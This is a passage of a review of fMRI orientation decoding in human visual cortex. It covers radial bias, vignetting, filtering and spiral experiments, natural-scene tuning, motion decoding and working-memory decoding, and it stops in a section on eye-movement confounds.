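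A radial preference alone should give each voxel one peak, so something else must shape these responses, though not necessarily columns. Furmanski and Engel reported in 2000 that V1 responds more strongly to vertical and horizontal stripes than to oblique ones. Such a preference gives every voxel two peaks, 90° apart, even if it extends smoothly across the cortex. Pratte and colleagues argue against coarse explanations because voxels with complex curves occur throughout V1. That counts against a bias confined to the region near the centre of gaze, but much less against one that covers all of V1. Voxels with three peaks are harder to explain by a preference for vertical and horizontal stripes.

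### Why filtering the image does not settle the scale

Spatial filtering appears to be a more direct approach. Smoothing an image (low-pass filtering) weakens its fine detail, and subtracting the smoothed image from the original (high-pass filtering) leaves mainly the fine detail. Decoding should survive smoothing if it relies on a broad map, and should survive the subtraction if it relies on irregular columns.

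Early results were mixed on whether pattern analyses use fine-scale structure. Op de Beeck argued in *Against hyperacuity in brain reading* (2010) that smoothing does little harm to these analyses, which would be surprising if they relied on structure finer than a voxel. Swisher, Gatenby and colleagues (2010), in *Multiscale pattern analysis of orientation-selective activity in the primary visual cortex*, found that smoothing made orientation decoding worse and that decoding was still possible after high-pass filtering. High-resolution imaging also revealed a reliable orientation signal at a scale of millimetres. They attributed this signal to irregularly arranged columns and the blood vessels that supply them, and expected pattern analysis to detect similar structures elsewhere in the brain.

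Freeman and colleagues reproduced both filtering results for orientation, then filtered the responses to the wedges in the same way and decoded the wedges' position. Accuracy fell with smoothing and survived high-pass filtering, almost as it had for orientation. V1 has a broad, smooth map of position in the visual field, and nobody thinks that decoding position depends on irregular orientation columns. The filtering results for orientation are therefore not evidence that decoding relies on columns.

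Part of the reason is that a broad map also contains fine detail. Preferred orientation changes steadily across V1 and then reverses at the border with V2, and this sharp reversal has fine spatial components. The way the map lies on the cortex adds more irregularities.

*Local opposite orientation preferences in V1* identifies another cause, which would apply even if the preference were perfectly uniform. Neighbouring voxels differ in how sensitive they are to neural activity, for instance because one contains mostly grey matter, where the neurons' cell bodies are, and the next mostly white matter. Suppose that all the grey matter in a small patch responds more to radial than to tangential stripes, by 0.04% of the signal. A voxel that is 90% grey matter then shows a difference of 0.036%, and a neighbour that is 30% grey matter shows 0.012%. High-pass filtering subtracts something close to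 their average, 0.024%, leaving +0.012% in one voxel and −0.012% in the other. The filtered image seems to show a fine pattern of opposite preferences, even though the cortex has only one preference, and a classifier can use that pattern.

Alink, Krugliak and colleagues (2013) note in *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps* that Gaussian smoothing is reversible, so it does not destroy information. A classifier that estimates how the voxels vary together can in principle undo the smoothing. Other common linear classifiers cannot fully undo it, and for them a drop in accuracy after smoothing reflects how large the signal is at each scale.

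In their own data, decoding of gratings was best, at over 80%, when the analysis kept only detail at a scale of about 5 mm. Accuracy was still 60% after the most severe high-pass filtering, and decoding also worked using only the average response of each quarter of V1. Each result is compatible with both a broad map that voxels sample with uneven sensitivity and a mixture of coarse and fine preferences, so the method does not distinguish between them here.

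### Spirals and the vertical preference

A better way to exclude the radial bias is to choose stimuli for which it makes no difference. A logarithmic spiral crosses every line from its centre at the same angle. If one spiral crosses at +45° and another at −45°, and both are centred on the point of gaze, they are at right angles to each other everywhere in the visual field. In the formula above, $\theta - \varphi$ is then 45° for one and −45° for the other. The cosine term is zero for both, so a purely radial preference gives the same response to the two spirals.

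Researchers could still decode spirals. Mannion, McDonald and Clifford, in *Discrimination of the local orientation structure of spiral Glass patterns* (2009), used Glass patterns (textures made of pairs of dots) with the pairs aligned along spirals. Alink and colleagues scanned 18 people at 3 tesla, with 2 mm voxels, as they viewed striped spirals and ordinary gratings. Accuracy in V1 was 77% for gratings and 69% for spirals, against a chance level of 50%. The lower accuracy for spirals fits with a radial bias that helps in decoding gratings, but the above-chance result shows that the bias is not required.

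Freeman, Heeger and Merriam replied in 2013 that spirals remove the radial bias but not every coarse bias. In the middle of the upper right quarter of the visual field, where $\varphi$ is 45°, one spiral is vertical and the other horizontal. In the middle of the upper left quarter, these orientations are swapped. If V1 generally prefers vertical stripes, one spiral will produce more activity in two opposite quarters and the other spiral in the remaining two. The radial bias produces the same layout for oblique gratings, and a classifier can use either bias just as easily.

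They found such a pattern, along with a preference for near-vertical stripes that was strongest near the centre of gaze. They could also predict which spiral a voxel preferred from its responses to gratings and its place in the visual field. *The basis of orientation decoding in human primary visual cortex*, a commentary on this work, says the prediction suggests that coarse biases are enough for decoding, but notes that the source of the signals remained controversial.

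The prediction alone is little evidence about scale, because it would succeed equally well if a voxel happened to contain more columns for vertical stripes. Such a voxel would prefer vertical gratings and also whichever spiral is vertical at its location in the visual field. The spiral preferences varied over whole quarters of the visual field, which supports a coarse source. Alink and colleagues had also seen a vertical preference in their own spiral data.

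The vertical preference for spirals and the radial preference for gratings were both small. Fitted to the responses in V1, their amplitudes were about 0.021% and 0.025% of the signal, respectively, on top of an overall response of more than 2%. Sasaki and colleagues had reported a radial advantage of at least 20%. The experiments differed in too many ways to say why the results were so different, but even a tiny difference is enough for a classifier if it is reliable.

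Alink and colleagues also cut each ring into 36 tiles and swapped every other tile between the two gratings, or between the two spirals. Each pair still had opposite orientations at every place, but both members now looked like similar patchworks. Accuracy fell to 64% for the patchwork gratings and 62% for the patchwork spirals. The radial preference shrank to about a tenth of its original size. If each bit of cortex simply preferred radial stripes, swapping tiles should have reversed the sign of the effect in half the tiles without changing its size. Alink and colleagues suggest that the preference may depend partly on signals from neighbouring or higher areas that respond to the overall shape of the stimulus. If so, the formula with a fixed $b$ for every voxel is too simple, and researchers cannot safely subtract a bias measured with one stimulus from the responses to another.

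### Neighbouring voxels with opposite preferences

In 2017 the same group reanalyzed these data with a test designed to account for uneven sensitivity. Differences in sensitivity can strengthen or weaken a voxel's preference but should not reverse it. If the radial bias is the only source of orientation signals, voxels in a small patch of V1 should vary in how strongly they prefer radial stripes, but none should reliably prefer tangential ones.

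*Local opposite orientation preferences in V1* reports the analysis of the gratings and intact spirals for all 18 people. The analysis used four patches of V1, each representing the middle of one quarter of the visual field, where one of the two oblique gratings is roughly radial and the other roughly tangential. Using only the training data, the researchers labelled each voxel radial or tangential, according to which grating produced the larger response. They then trained and tested classifiers on all the voxels, on the radial ones alone and on the tangential ones alone.

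| Voxels used | Gratings | Voxels used | Spirals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74% | All | 68% |
| Radial-preferring | 75% | Vertical-preferring | 68% |
| Tangential-preferring | 63% | Horizontal-preferring | 56% |

The 63% accuracy means that at least some of the tangential preferences were real. Noise gives some voxels the wrong label, so some would appear tangential even if every voxel actually preferred radial stripes. But those voxels would show their true preference in the test data, and a classifier that had learned to expect the opposite would perform at or below chance. A direct comparison also showed that preferences were consistent between the training and test data, with an average similarity of 0.18 for tangential voxels and 0.33 for radial ones, where zero means no consistency. The result for horizontal preferences was much weaker, at 56% accuracy and a similarity of 0.09.

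The radial bias also appeared in these data, but only in a slight majority of voxels. About 56% responded more to the radial grating and 44% to the tangential one. Noise in the estimates pushes such a split toward 50/50, so the true majority was probably larger. The study had less data per person than Freeman's group, but from many more people.

This reply is the hardest to explain by radial bias alone, because it does not depend on filtering or on a baseline. Preferences of opposite sign within a small patch require either something that varies over a short distance or another influence that outweighs the radial bias in part of the patch. Vignetting is one rival explanation of that kind.

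### Why another source need not be columns

Pratte's experiments and the opposite preferences found in 2017 make it very unlikely that the radial bias is the only source of orientation information in ordinary fMRI, but they don't show that columns are another source. The remaining information could come from an uneven sample of columns, but it could also come from a vertical preference, a preference for both vertical and horizontal stripes, the edges of the stimulus, or veins. Excluding one coarse bias, as the spirals did, leaves the others in place.

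In their 2017 paper, Alink's group favour the vascular explanation and do not claim that standard fMRI measures columns inside a voxel. On the vascular explanation, the signal would still originate in the columns, but the pattern across voxels would reflect the arrangement of blood vessels, and nobody could read the layout of the columns from it.

Moving the voxel grid gives somewhat more direct evidence, though the two attempts disagree. Freeman, Heeger and Merriam shifted the scanned slices by 1 mm, half a voxel, between odd and even runs. Training on one position and testing on the other did not reduce accuracy for gratings or spirals, which counts against any explanation that depends on exactly which columns fall inside each voxel. Alink's group instead shifted the test images by 1 mm in software after the scan, and accuracy dropped significantly for four of six sets of voxels. But a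 half-voxel shift in software averages adjacent voxels and so blurs the image, which could lower accuracy on its own. Shifting the slices in the scanner is therefore the cleaner test, although it does not rule out a contribution from the longer irregularities in the columns.

Stronger evidence for columns would come from mapping a person's columns at high resolution and then checking whether each of that person's 3 mm voxels prefers the orientations that the columns within it over-represent. A radial map would not predict this match once the analysis has accounted for each voxel's place in the visual field. Pratte and colleagues expect columns to contribute something, since high-resolution fMRI can detect them. That is reasonable, but their experiments did not isolate this contribution, so they do not show how large it is.

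Many uses of orientation decoding do not depend on the source of the voxels' orientation preferences. For example, Kamitani and Tong's experiment with overlapping gratings showed that attention changes V1 activity in favour of the attended orientation. Freeman and colleagues accept this conclusion but object to treating V1 as a precedent for inferring columns in other areas.

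## The edge of the stimulus as a source of orientation signals

In 2014, Thomas Carlson showed in a simulation that orientation decoding doesn't require voxels to prefer some orientations to others, as they would with uneven columns, selective veins or a radial map. Every simulated voxel sampled the same even mixture of orientation filters, and the grating filled a ring around the centre of gaze, as in most experiments. The voxels still responded differently to different orientations, because their average response was larger where the stripes met the edge of the ring at a right angle.

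### How a window changes a grating

An endless grating of smooth stripes contains a single orientation and a single spatial frequency, which is the number of stripes per degree of the visual field. In an experiment, people see the grating through a window, such as a ring. This multiplies the grating by a function that is 1 inside the ring and 0 outside it, which adds other orientations and frequencies.

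A window that fades in and out smoothly is the easiest to work through. Suppose that vertical stripes have a frequency of $k = 1$ cycle per degree and that their contrast rises and falls from left to right with a frequency of $m = 0.3$. The image is then

$$\tfrac12(1+\cos 2\pi mx)\cos 2\pi kx = \tfrac12\cos 2\pi kx + \tfrac14\cos 2\pi(k+m)x + \tfrac14\cos 2\pi(k-m)x.$$

The window adds two fainter vertical gratings, at 1.3 and 0.7 cycles per degree. If the contrast instead rises and falls from top to bottom, along the stripes, the two extra gratings tilt about 17° to either side of vertical. Their frequency is √(1² + 0.3²) ≈ 1.04 cycles per degree, almost the same as the original. So a contrast change across the stripes spreads energy to other frequencies, while a change along the stripes spreads it mainly to other orientations.

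A group of neurons might respond equally to all orientations, but only to frequencies between 0.84 and 1.19 cycles per degree. When the contrast changes along the stripes, all three gratings fall within this range, and their energy, the sum of the squared amplitudes, is ¼ + 1/16 + 1/16 = 0.375. When the contrast changes across the stripes, only the original grating falls within the range, and the energy is 0.25. Turning the grating by 90° behind a fixed window can therefore raise the group's response by half, even though the group has no orientation preference. Real neurons have less sharply limited frequency ranges, so the difference would be smaller.

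A hard edge contains contrast changes at many frequencies, all in the direction perpendicular to the edge. The response is therefore largest when the stripes meet the edge at a right angle. Radial stripes meet the inner and outer edges of a ring around the centre of gaze at this angle, so they produce the largest response there.

### A radial map without orientation preferences

Roth, Heeger and Merriam worked out this explanation in their 2018 paper, *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*. They called the effect vignetting because any change in contrast produces it, whether or not the stimulus has an edge. They also built a new model of V1, partly because Clifford and Mannion had suggested in 2015 that Carlson's result was a computing artifact.

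The model passes an image through filters for six orientations and 15 frequency bands. The filters cover all orientations and frequencies evenly, so none has an advantage. To simulate a voxel, Roth, Heeger and Merriam took the frequency band with the largest response and added up the responses of its six orientation filters at one place in the visual field. For the gratings that Freeman's group had used in 2011, the simulated voxels produced the same kind of radial map that the group had found in people.

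Fading the edge of the ring, as that group had done, does not remove the effect. A gradual change in contrast spreads vignetting over a larger part of the visual field. The width of the ring may matter more. The ring of 2011 was 5° wide, so no part of it was more than 2.5° from an edge. Kamitani and Tong's ring extended from 1.5° to 10°. Kriegeskorte suggested in his review, published with *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*, that vignetting may not have reached its interior, where receptive fields are also smaller. (A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual field in which a stimulus affects it.)

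Vignetting changes how a radial map should be interpreted. If the map arises because V1 neurons respond more strongly to radial stripes, a classifier that uses it is using a property of the neurons. If vignetting produces the map, the same classifier could succeed even in an area whose neurons do not distinguish orientations. Neither explanation requires columns, so Roth, Heeger and Merriam saw Carlson's result as consistent with the 2011 conclusion. Kriegeskorte objected that the result fundamentally changed the account, since Freeman's group had attributed the map to the neurons. He is right that it changes what decoding reveals about the neurons.

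The problem may extend beyond V1 and fMRI. In 2015, Ling and colleagues decoded orientation from the lateral geniculate nucleus using gratings shown in a ring. Roth, Heeger and Merriam point out that vignetting could explain this result. They say the same of a mouse study by Sun and colleagues, in which the grating filled a screen 75° across. Mouse receptive fields are at least ten times as large as those of primates, so many could have overlapped the edges of the screen.

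Kay, another reviewer of the paper, thought it was not yet clear that single-neuron studies needed to be reinterpreted. The more recent *Shared computational principles for mouse superior colliculus and primate population orientation selectivity* makes the concern more concrete. It compares imaging of single neurons in the mouse superior colliculus, a visual area in the midbrain, with simulated receptive fields that have a centre and a surround but no built-in orientation preference. The simulation produced radial preferences that depended on the edge's orientation and resembled the preferences in the imaging data.

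### The same gratings behind rings and spokes

If vignetting produces the radial map, a different window should produce a different map. Roth, Heeger and Merriam tested this by showing 13 people the same gratings behind two kinds of window. A "radial modulator" divided the grating into concentric rings, so its contrast changed with distance from the centre of gaze. An "angular modulator" divided it into spokes, so its contrast changed around the circle. Radial stripes are perpendicular to the edges of the rings, and tangential stripes are perpendicular to the edges of the spokes. The model therefore predicted a radial map behind the rings and a tangential map behind the spokes.

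The grating stepped through 16 orientations every 24 seconds, while the window stayed fixed during each run. The window alone could not make a voxel's signal rise and fall with the cycle, so any such change had to come from the grating or its interaction with the window. Five people took part at 3 tesla, with voxels of about 2 mm, and eight at 7 tesla, with voxels of 1.2 or 0.9 mm. Some windows had hard edges, and others had gradual ones.

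The maps changed as predicted at both field strengths and with both hard-edged and smooth windows. Voxels that preferred one orientation behind the rings tended to prefer the perpendicular orientation behind the spokes. A preference that comes from the neurons' own tuning, whether through columns or a radial bias, should stay the same when only the window changes.

The same reversal appeared in decoding. A classifier trained and tested with the same window was highly accurate. When the researchers trained it with one window and tested it with the other, its accuracy fell below chance, which meant its errors were systematic. When they shifted all the orientation labels for one window by 90°, accuracy returned almost to the level for a single window. The classifier had evidently been choosing orientations at right angles to the correct ones. Later studies of memory used the same kind of windows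 to separate a grating's orientation from the activity it produces.

Accuracy after the shift was slightly lower than with a single window, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.046). Both windows shared the circular inner and outer borders of the display, so voxels near those borders should not have reversed completely. But Roth, Heeger and Merriam acknowledge that orientation signals unrelated to vignetting could also explain the difference.

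The model predicted the orientation preferences of individual voxels much less well than it predicted the reversal. The researchers measured each voxel's population receptive field, the part of the visual field it responds to as a whole, and took the model's response there as the prediction. Predicted and measured preferences correlated at 0.26 behind the rings and 0.20 behind the spokes. Errors in locating the receptive fields, measuring the preferences and aligning different scanning sessions would all lower these correlations. The model also leaves out changes in preferred spatial frequency with distance from the centre of gaze.

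The researchers originally inferred from these correlations that vignetting was a primary source of the large-scale map, but they removed that sentence after a reviewer questioned it. Kriegeskorte added that a very poor model can explain a tiny part of the data and still be highly significant. The reversal is better evidence because it does not depend on how well the model predicts each voxel.

It is harder to say how much vignetting contributes in an ordinary experiment. A normal grating has contrast changes only near its borders, whereas rings and spokes create them throughout the display. With rings and spokes, a strong signal from the window could therefore hide the neurons' own weaker orientation preference.

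Roth, Heeger and Merriam nevertheless concluded that large-scale bias from vignetting was the main source of orientation information in voxels of 1 mm or more. They reasoned that smaller voxels should strengthen a signal from columns but leave vignetting unchanged, and they saw no sign of columns even at 0.9 mm. This is evidence against a large contribution from columns in their data. When the reviewers asked them whether decoding would still work without vignetting, they replied that they could not tell from the experiment, though they thought vignetting was likely to be the only source of orientation information.

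### Decoding away from the edge

Carlson's own group had already tested whether decoding needs the edge. Wardle, Ritchie and colleagues (2017), in *Edge-related activity is not necessary to explain orientation decoding*, measured the receptive fields of V1 voxels and trained classifiers on voxels that responded to different parts of a large ring-shaped grating. If the edges supplied the information, accuracy should have peaked at both the inner and the outer edge. It peaked only for voxels near the inner edge, which were also close to the centre of gaze. Orientation was decodable across the whole grating, and the voxels with the largest classifier weights were scattered almost at random, with a modest concentration near the centre of gaze.

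Wardle and colleagues concluded that activity from the stimulus edge was probably not necessary for decoding. Roth, Heeger and Merriam disagreed in their reply to the reviewers. A voxel's receptive field usually has no sharp boundary, so a voxel whose receptive field is centred far from the edge may still respond weakly to it. An undetected response may still exist, and a classifier can combine many responses that are too weak to detect in single voxels.

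This is a good reason not to treat the middle of the grating as free of vignetting. It doesn't explain as well why the peak was missing at the outer edge, where the signal should have been strongest. The scattered weights are weaker evidence because correlated noise could have scattered them, as with Kamitani and Tong's maps. The results suggest that vignetting was not the only source, but they don't rule out that it contributed in any part of the ring.

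Vignetting also offers a new explanation for the mix of radial and tangential preferences that Alink's group reported in 2017. Roth, Heeger and Merriam note that those stimuli had edges pointing toward the centre of gaze as well as the usual circular ones. The circular edges should increase responses to radial stripes, and the other edges should increase responses to tangential ones. Voxels in the same small patch of V1 could therefore have opposite preferences, depending on which edge was closer to their receptive fields, even if columns and veins contributed nothing.

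Kriegeskorte co-wrote the 2017 paper and reviewed this one. He thought the reasoning made sense and that the extra edges complicated the interpretation of his group's results. He suggested a simulation to check the size of the effect and offered to share the stimuli. Without that simulation, vignetting is a plausible but unproven explanation of the tangential preferences.

The spirals are harder to explain this way. Both spirals in *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1* meet circular and radial edges at 45°, so either kind of edge should change the response to both spirals equally. Corners, where two edges meet, could still favour one spiral over the other. But a preference for vertical stripes, which 58% of voxels showed in the same data, seems a simpler explanation for how a classifier could tell the spirals apart.

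### Orientation tuning after the correction

If every voxel might respond to the edge, researchers cannot remove vignetting by selecting voxels. They can instead calculate how much of each voxel's response vignetting could explain and look for orientation preferences in the rest. *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1* (Roth, Kay and Merriam, 2022) did this with photographs instead of gratings.

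The data came from eight people, who each saw 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 sessions in a 7-tesla scanner, with 1.8 mm voxels. The researchers compared two models of each voxel's responses. Both models pass each photograph, including its grey surround, through filters for eight orientations and seven frequency bands, then read out the result at the voxel's population receptive field.

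- The constrained model adds up the eight orientations in each band. It has seven weights and a constant, or 8 parameters. It can reproduce vignetting, which changes the total energy in a band, but it cannot represent a preference for any orientation.
- The full model gives each of the 56 filters its own weight and has 57 parameters with the constant. It can represent both vignetting and a real orientation preference.

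The researchers fitted the models to half of each person's photographs, usually 5,000, and predicted the responses to the other half. They scored the predictions with $R^2$, the share of the variation in a voxel's responses that a model explains. The mean $R^2$ was 0.0311 for the full model and 0.0310 for the constrained one, and the medians were 0.0204 and 0.0212. These scores are so close that orientation at first appears to add nothing.

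But the full model has 49 extra parameters, and estimating them from noisy data makes its predictions worse. When a model explains only a few percent of the variation, each unnecessary parameter lowers the expected $R^2$ on new data by about $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training images. Here the expected loss is about

$$\frac{49}{5000}\approx 0.01,$$

which is a third of everything either model explained on average. Without any orientation information, the full model should have lost by about this much. Instead it roughly broke even, so the near-tie itself suggests that orientation explained something like 1% of the variation.

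The loss is roughly the same for every voxel, but the gain depends on how much signal the voxel has. If orientation explains 2% of one voxel's responses, the full model improves $R^2$ by about 0.01. If it explains only 0.2% of another's, the full model does worse by about 0.008. Averaging over such voxels can hide a real preference in those with more signal. Roth and colleagues measured signal quality by how well they could fit a voxel's receptive field in a separate experiment. As expected, the full model's advantage increased with signal quality (r = 0.24). The voxels with good signals tended to lie away from the centre of gaze.

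The researchers found each voxel's preferred orientation by calculating how its fitted model would respond to gratings at 30 orientations. The preferences changed smoothly across the visual field. They were closer to a radial map than to a map in which every voxel preferred vertical, or one in which each voxel preferred either vertical or horizontal depending on its position. The radial pattern was clearest 2° to 4° from the centre of gaze, and stronger directly above, below and beside the centre than along the diagonals. The researchers did not find the vertical preference that Freeman, Heeger and Merriam had reported in 2013, but the signals near the centre of gaze were too weak to rule it out there.

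They then checked whether vignetting had produced the full model's orientation map. They removed from the data everything that the constrained model could explain and fitted the full model to the rest, and the map was almost unchanged. When they fitted the full model only to the constrained model's predictions, the preferred orientations showed no visible order. Vignetting, at least as the constrained model describes it, therefore cannot explain the map.

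The correction still depends on that description. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that the size and extent of vignetting depend on how neural responses scale with contrast, which is unresolved, although they think this is unlikely to affect their main results. The model leaves out interactions between a neuron's receptive field and its surroundings, which could also matter.

The smooth map is strong evidence that V1 has a large-scale orientation preference of its own. This preference could arise because more neurons prefer radial stripes or because those neurons fire more strongly. The result does not show how much a classifier relies on this map when people look at ordinary gratings. The researchers note that they did no pattern decoding and that columns may still contribute to fMRI signals.

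In a 2025 conference report, Olman found further evidence for a radial preference but no reliable columns at 0.6 mm. The gratings were large, and the analysis used parts of V1 that represent the area near the centre of gaze. Of the 16 people scanned, 13 provided high-quality data. On average, 76% of the voxels in the selected regions responded to the gratings, so a general lack of signal does not explain the lack of reliable columns. The preferred orientations of single voxels did not agree between the first and second halves of a session, and average selectivity was no higher than noise alone would produce. Across the voxels together, however, Olman found a reliable radial bias.

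These findings are compatible because averaging many voxels preserves a preference they share, as in Freeman's grouped voxels, even when each voxel's measurement is mostly noise. A 0.6 mm voxel mixes signals from fewer columns than a 3 mm voxel, but it also contains less than a hundredth of the tissue, so its signal is much noisier.

Olman also found that calculated selectivity changed with depth in the cortex, but only because the signal-to-noise ratio changed too. Noise makes a voxel's responses to eight orientations unequal even if the voxel has no preference, so a noisier layer can seem more selective.

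### The same weakness in motion decoding

Direction of motion presents a similar problem. Classifiers can decode the direction of moving dots more accurately from V1 than from MT+, a group of areas specialized for motion. This is surprising because in monkeys about 85% of neurons in area MT prefer a particular direction and are organized in columns. Only 20 to 30% of V1 neurons prefer a direction, and V1 has no direction columns.

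Wang, Merriam and colleagues (2014), in *Motion Direction Biases and Decoding in Human Visual Cortex*, traced the difference to the window around the dots. Four people viewed dots moving in eight directions inside a large ring. In V1 and the neighbouring areas V2 and V3, voxels near each edge of the ring responded most strongly to motion from that edge into the ring, which was toward the centre of gaze at the outer edge and away from it at the inner edge. Responses were largest at the edge where the motion began and declined with distance from it.

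To separate the effect of the window from that of gaze position, Wang and colleagues next showed moving dots in two circles, one on each side of the centre of gaze. The voxels' preferences followed the edges of the circles rather than motion toward or away from the centre of gaze. This bias also predicted how accurately a classifier could decode direction. MT+ showed no clear bias of this kind, which explains why V1 could give higher accuracy despite having fewer direction-selective neurons. The researchers concluded that motion decoding with fMRI depends little, if at all, on how direction-selective neurons are arranged.

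The problem is still relevant to current work. In *Single-Trial fMRI Decoding of 3D Motion with Stereoscopic and Perspective Cues*, Wen, Thompson and colleagues (2025) decoded whether dots appeared to move toward or away from the viewer. They concluded that biases tied to position in the visual field could explain decoding in V1 and MST (part of MT+). They considered MT and FST, another motion-related area, less affected.

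Their tests separate the areas less clearly than that. In the six people with receptive-field measurements, they compared decoding from voxels whose receptive fields lay near the horizontal midline, where the dots in one condition moved radially, and from other voxels. Accuracy near the midline was about 4 percentage points higher in V1, 6 in MT and 5 in MST, but only the difference in MT was statistically significant. With six people, a test can easily miss a moderate bias. The researchers also caution that FST's receptive fields are too large to map reliably with a display of this size.

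A control that changed what people perceived gives better evidence about FST. Wen and colleagues rotated the image in each eye by 90°, which removed the impression of motion in depth but preserved the amount of motion on the retina. In the seven participants, decoding accuracy fell in FST but did not change significantly in MT. The circular window was the same in both versions, so its edge alone is unlikely to explain the drop in FST.

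## Decoding a remembered orientation

When a person remembers a grating that is no longer on the screen, V1 has no visible grating or edges to respond to. In 2009, two groups reported that a classifier could still identify which orientation a person was holding in working memory, the ability to keep information in mind for a few seconds in order to use it.

In *Decoding reveals the contents of visual working memory in early visual areas*, Harrison and Tong showed people two gratings in succession, roughly at right angles, and then a cue indicating which to remember. After an 11-second delay, a third grating appeared, and participants judged which way it was rotated from the remembered one. A classifier given voxel activity from V1 to V4 during the delay identified the remembered orientation more than 80% of the time, against a chance level of 50%. Every trial contained both gratings, so a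 lingering response to the stimuli could not reveal which one the person had been told to remember.

In *Stimulus-Specific Delay Activity in Human Primary Visual Cortex*, Serences, Ester and colleagues (2009) showed people a single coloured grating and asked them to remember either its colour or its orientation. The pattern of activity in V1 during the delay distinguished only the feature they were trying to remember. Awh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Oregon's *Decoding short-term memory with fMRI* that when people remembered the orientation, the pattern contained no information about the colour they had just been staring at. V1's average activity barely rose during the delay, so earlier studies that looked for a sustained increase would have missed the effect.

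The basic finding has held up. *Working memory signals in early visual cortex* (2024) reconstructed remembered orientations from V1, V2 and V3 at 12% above chance, starting about five seconds into the delay. It found these signals even in people with weak visual imagery.

### From viewed gratings to remembered ones

Harrison and Tong also trained a classifier on gratings that people viewed but ignored while doing a letter task at the centre of gaze, and it could decode the remembered orientations. *A gradual transition toward categorical representations along the visual hierarchy* sets out the usual reasoning. Since people weren't attending to the training gratings, the classifier must have learned the response driven by the stimulus itself, and its success during the delay implies that memory depends on the same orientation-selective neurons. Serences and colleagues similarly described the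 memory patterns in V1 as reasonable "copies" of those evoked by a stimulus. These results led to the theory of sensory recruitment, which holds that the visual system stores a feature with the same machinery it uses to perceive it.

The transfer shows that one weighted sum of voxels separates both the viewed and the remembered orientations. This is a stronger result than decoding memory alone, but the two patterns need not be identical. Suppose the classifier has learned from a radial map that extra activity in voxels representing locations above and below the centre of gaze means "vertical". It will then output "vertical" whenever something raises activity in those voxels during the delay. This could be a reactivated memory of the stripes or attention to the top and bottom of the screen.

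Classifiers trained on viewed gratings usually decode remembered orientations less well than classifiers trained on memory data, especially in parietal cortex, toward the back and top of the brain. A weaker signal during the delay is unlikely to explain this gap, because it would lower the accuracy of both classifiers.

Recordings in monkeys also challenge the idea of a copy. Chu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Does neural activity in human V1 persist during working memory* that single neurons in macaque V1 rarely stay active above baseline during a delay. If human V1 behaves the same way, the decodable signal may mostly reflect input from other areas, since the BOLD signal follows a region's input more closely than its output.

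### A line instead of a grating

Kwak and Curtis (2022), in *Unveiling the abstract format of mnemonic representations*, proposed that people remember only what the task requires. Someone who will be asked for an angle can forget the stripes and remember a line at that angle.

The researchers scanned 11 people, who remembered either the orientation of a drifting grating or the direction of a cloud of moving dots. After 12 seconds, the participants turned a new grating or cloud of dots to match. The gratings had three possible orientations, 60° apart, and the researchers merged opposite directions of motion so that the dots also had three possible axes. In several areas, a classifier trained on delay activity for gratings could decode the remembered motion axis, and one trained on dots could decode the remembered orientation. This transfer failed during viewing, so gratings and dots produced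 similar patterns only when people had to remember them.

To see what the shared pattern looked like, Kwak and Curtis projected it back into the visual field. Each voxel $j$ has a receptive field centred at $(x_j, y_j)$ with width $\sigma_j$. They multiplied each receptive field by the voxel's delay activity $\beta_j$ and added up the results:

$$S(x,y)=\sum_j \beta_j\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x_j-x)^2+(y_j-y)^2}{2\sigma_j^2}\right).$$

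The resulting map showed a stripe through the centre of gaze at the remembered angle. For motion, the stripe was stronger at the end the dots had moved toward. When Kwak and Curtis fed their gratings to a model of V1 that includes vignetting, the simulated stripe ran at right angles to the one in the data. The simulated stripe matched the data when they fed the model simple lines instead.

That comparison relied on a simulation of the responses the gratings should have produced. Duan and Curtis (2024), in *Visual working memories are abstractions of percepts*, tested the same idea with measured responses. They used the ring and spoke windows with which Roth, Heeger and Merriam had reversed the orientation map. Sixteen people saw a grating behind one of these windows for 1.5 seconds, remembered its orientation for 12 seconds and then reproduced it. The memory analysis used only the second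 half of the delay, to exclude the response to the stimulus. In a separate session, the same people compared the contrast of two such gratings and had no reason to remember the orientation.

The results for V1 to V3 were as follows.

| Trained on | Tested on | Same window | Other window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing | Viewing | Decoded | Not decoded |
| Memory | Memory | Decoded | Decoded |
| Viewing, rings | Memory | Decoded | Decoded |
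| Viewing, spokes | Memory | Not decoded | Not decoded |

The first row repeats the reversal described earlier. If spokes turn the map by 90°, a 15° grating behind spokes resembles a 105° grating behind rings. That is halfway between the two wrong answers, 75° and 135°, so a classifier trained on rings should almost never choose the right one. By the late delay, the difference between the windows had disappeared (second row). In the last two rows, a classifier trained on viewing worked only if the window had produced a map aligned with the stripes. The reconstructed maps were consistent with these results. Viewing a grating behind spokes produced a stripe at right angles to the grating in V1 and V2, whereas remembering it produced a stripe along the grating's orientation.

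This rules out a full copy of the viewed pattern, since a copy would have included the effect of the window. In the earlier successes, a classifier trained on ordinary gratings in a ring may have transferred to memory because the edges of the ring happened to favour the same radial map as the memory did.

It is less certain that people remember a line, at least for V1. Memory could instead reactivate V1's orientation-selective neurons everywhere, without the edges. Roth, Kay and Merriam found a radial preference in V1 that remained after they corrected for vignetting. Given that preference, reactivating the neurons for vertical would raise activity most above and below the centre of gaze, which the equation above would turn into a vertical stripe. An ordinary orientation code could therefore look like a line. The V1 model cannot test this possibility because its filters treat all orientations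 equally.

Two of the findings are hard to explain this way. A V1 neuron tuned to a direction of motion generally prefers edges at right angles to that direction, so reactivating it should produce a stripe across the remembered direction, but the stripe ran along it. The stripe also appeared in IPS0 and IPS1, parietal areas that have a map of space but no clear orientation tuning. A spatial code explains both results more easily, though it could still coexist in V1 with a reactivated orientation code. It cannot be a general format for memory, since there is no obvious way to store the colours that Serences and colleagues decoded as a line.

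### How an eye movement can imitate a memory

A person's gaze might drift slightly upward while they remember a vertical grating and sideways while they remember a horizontal one. The fixation dot would then lie just below the centre of gaze in the first case and just to one side in the second, so its image would fall on different parts of the retina. Because V1 has a retinotopic map, the two memories would produce different patterns of activity there even if no V1 neuron held information about the remembered stripes. If the drift is the same in every run, cross-validation will not reveal the confound.

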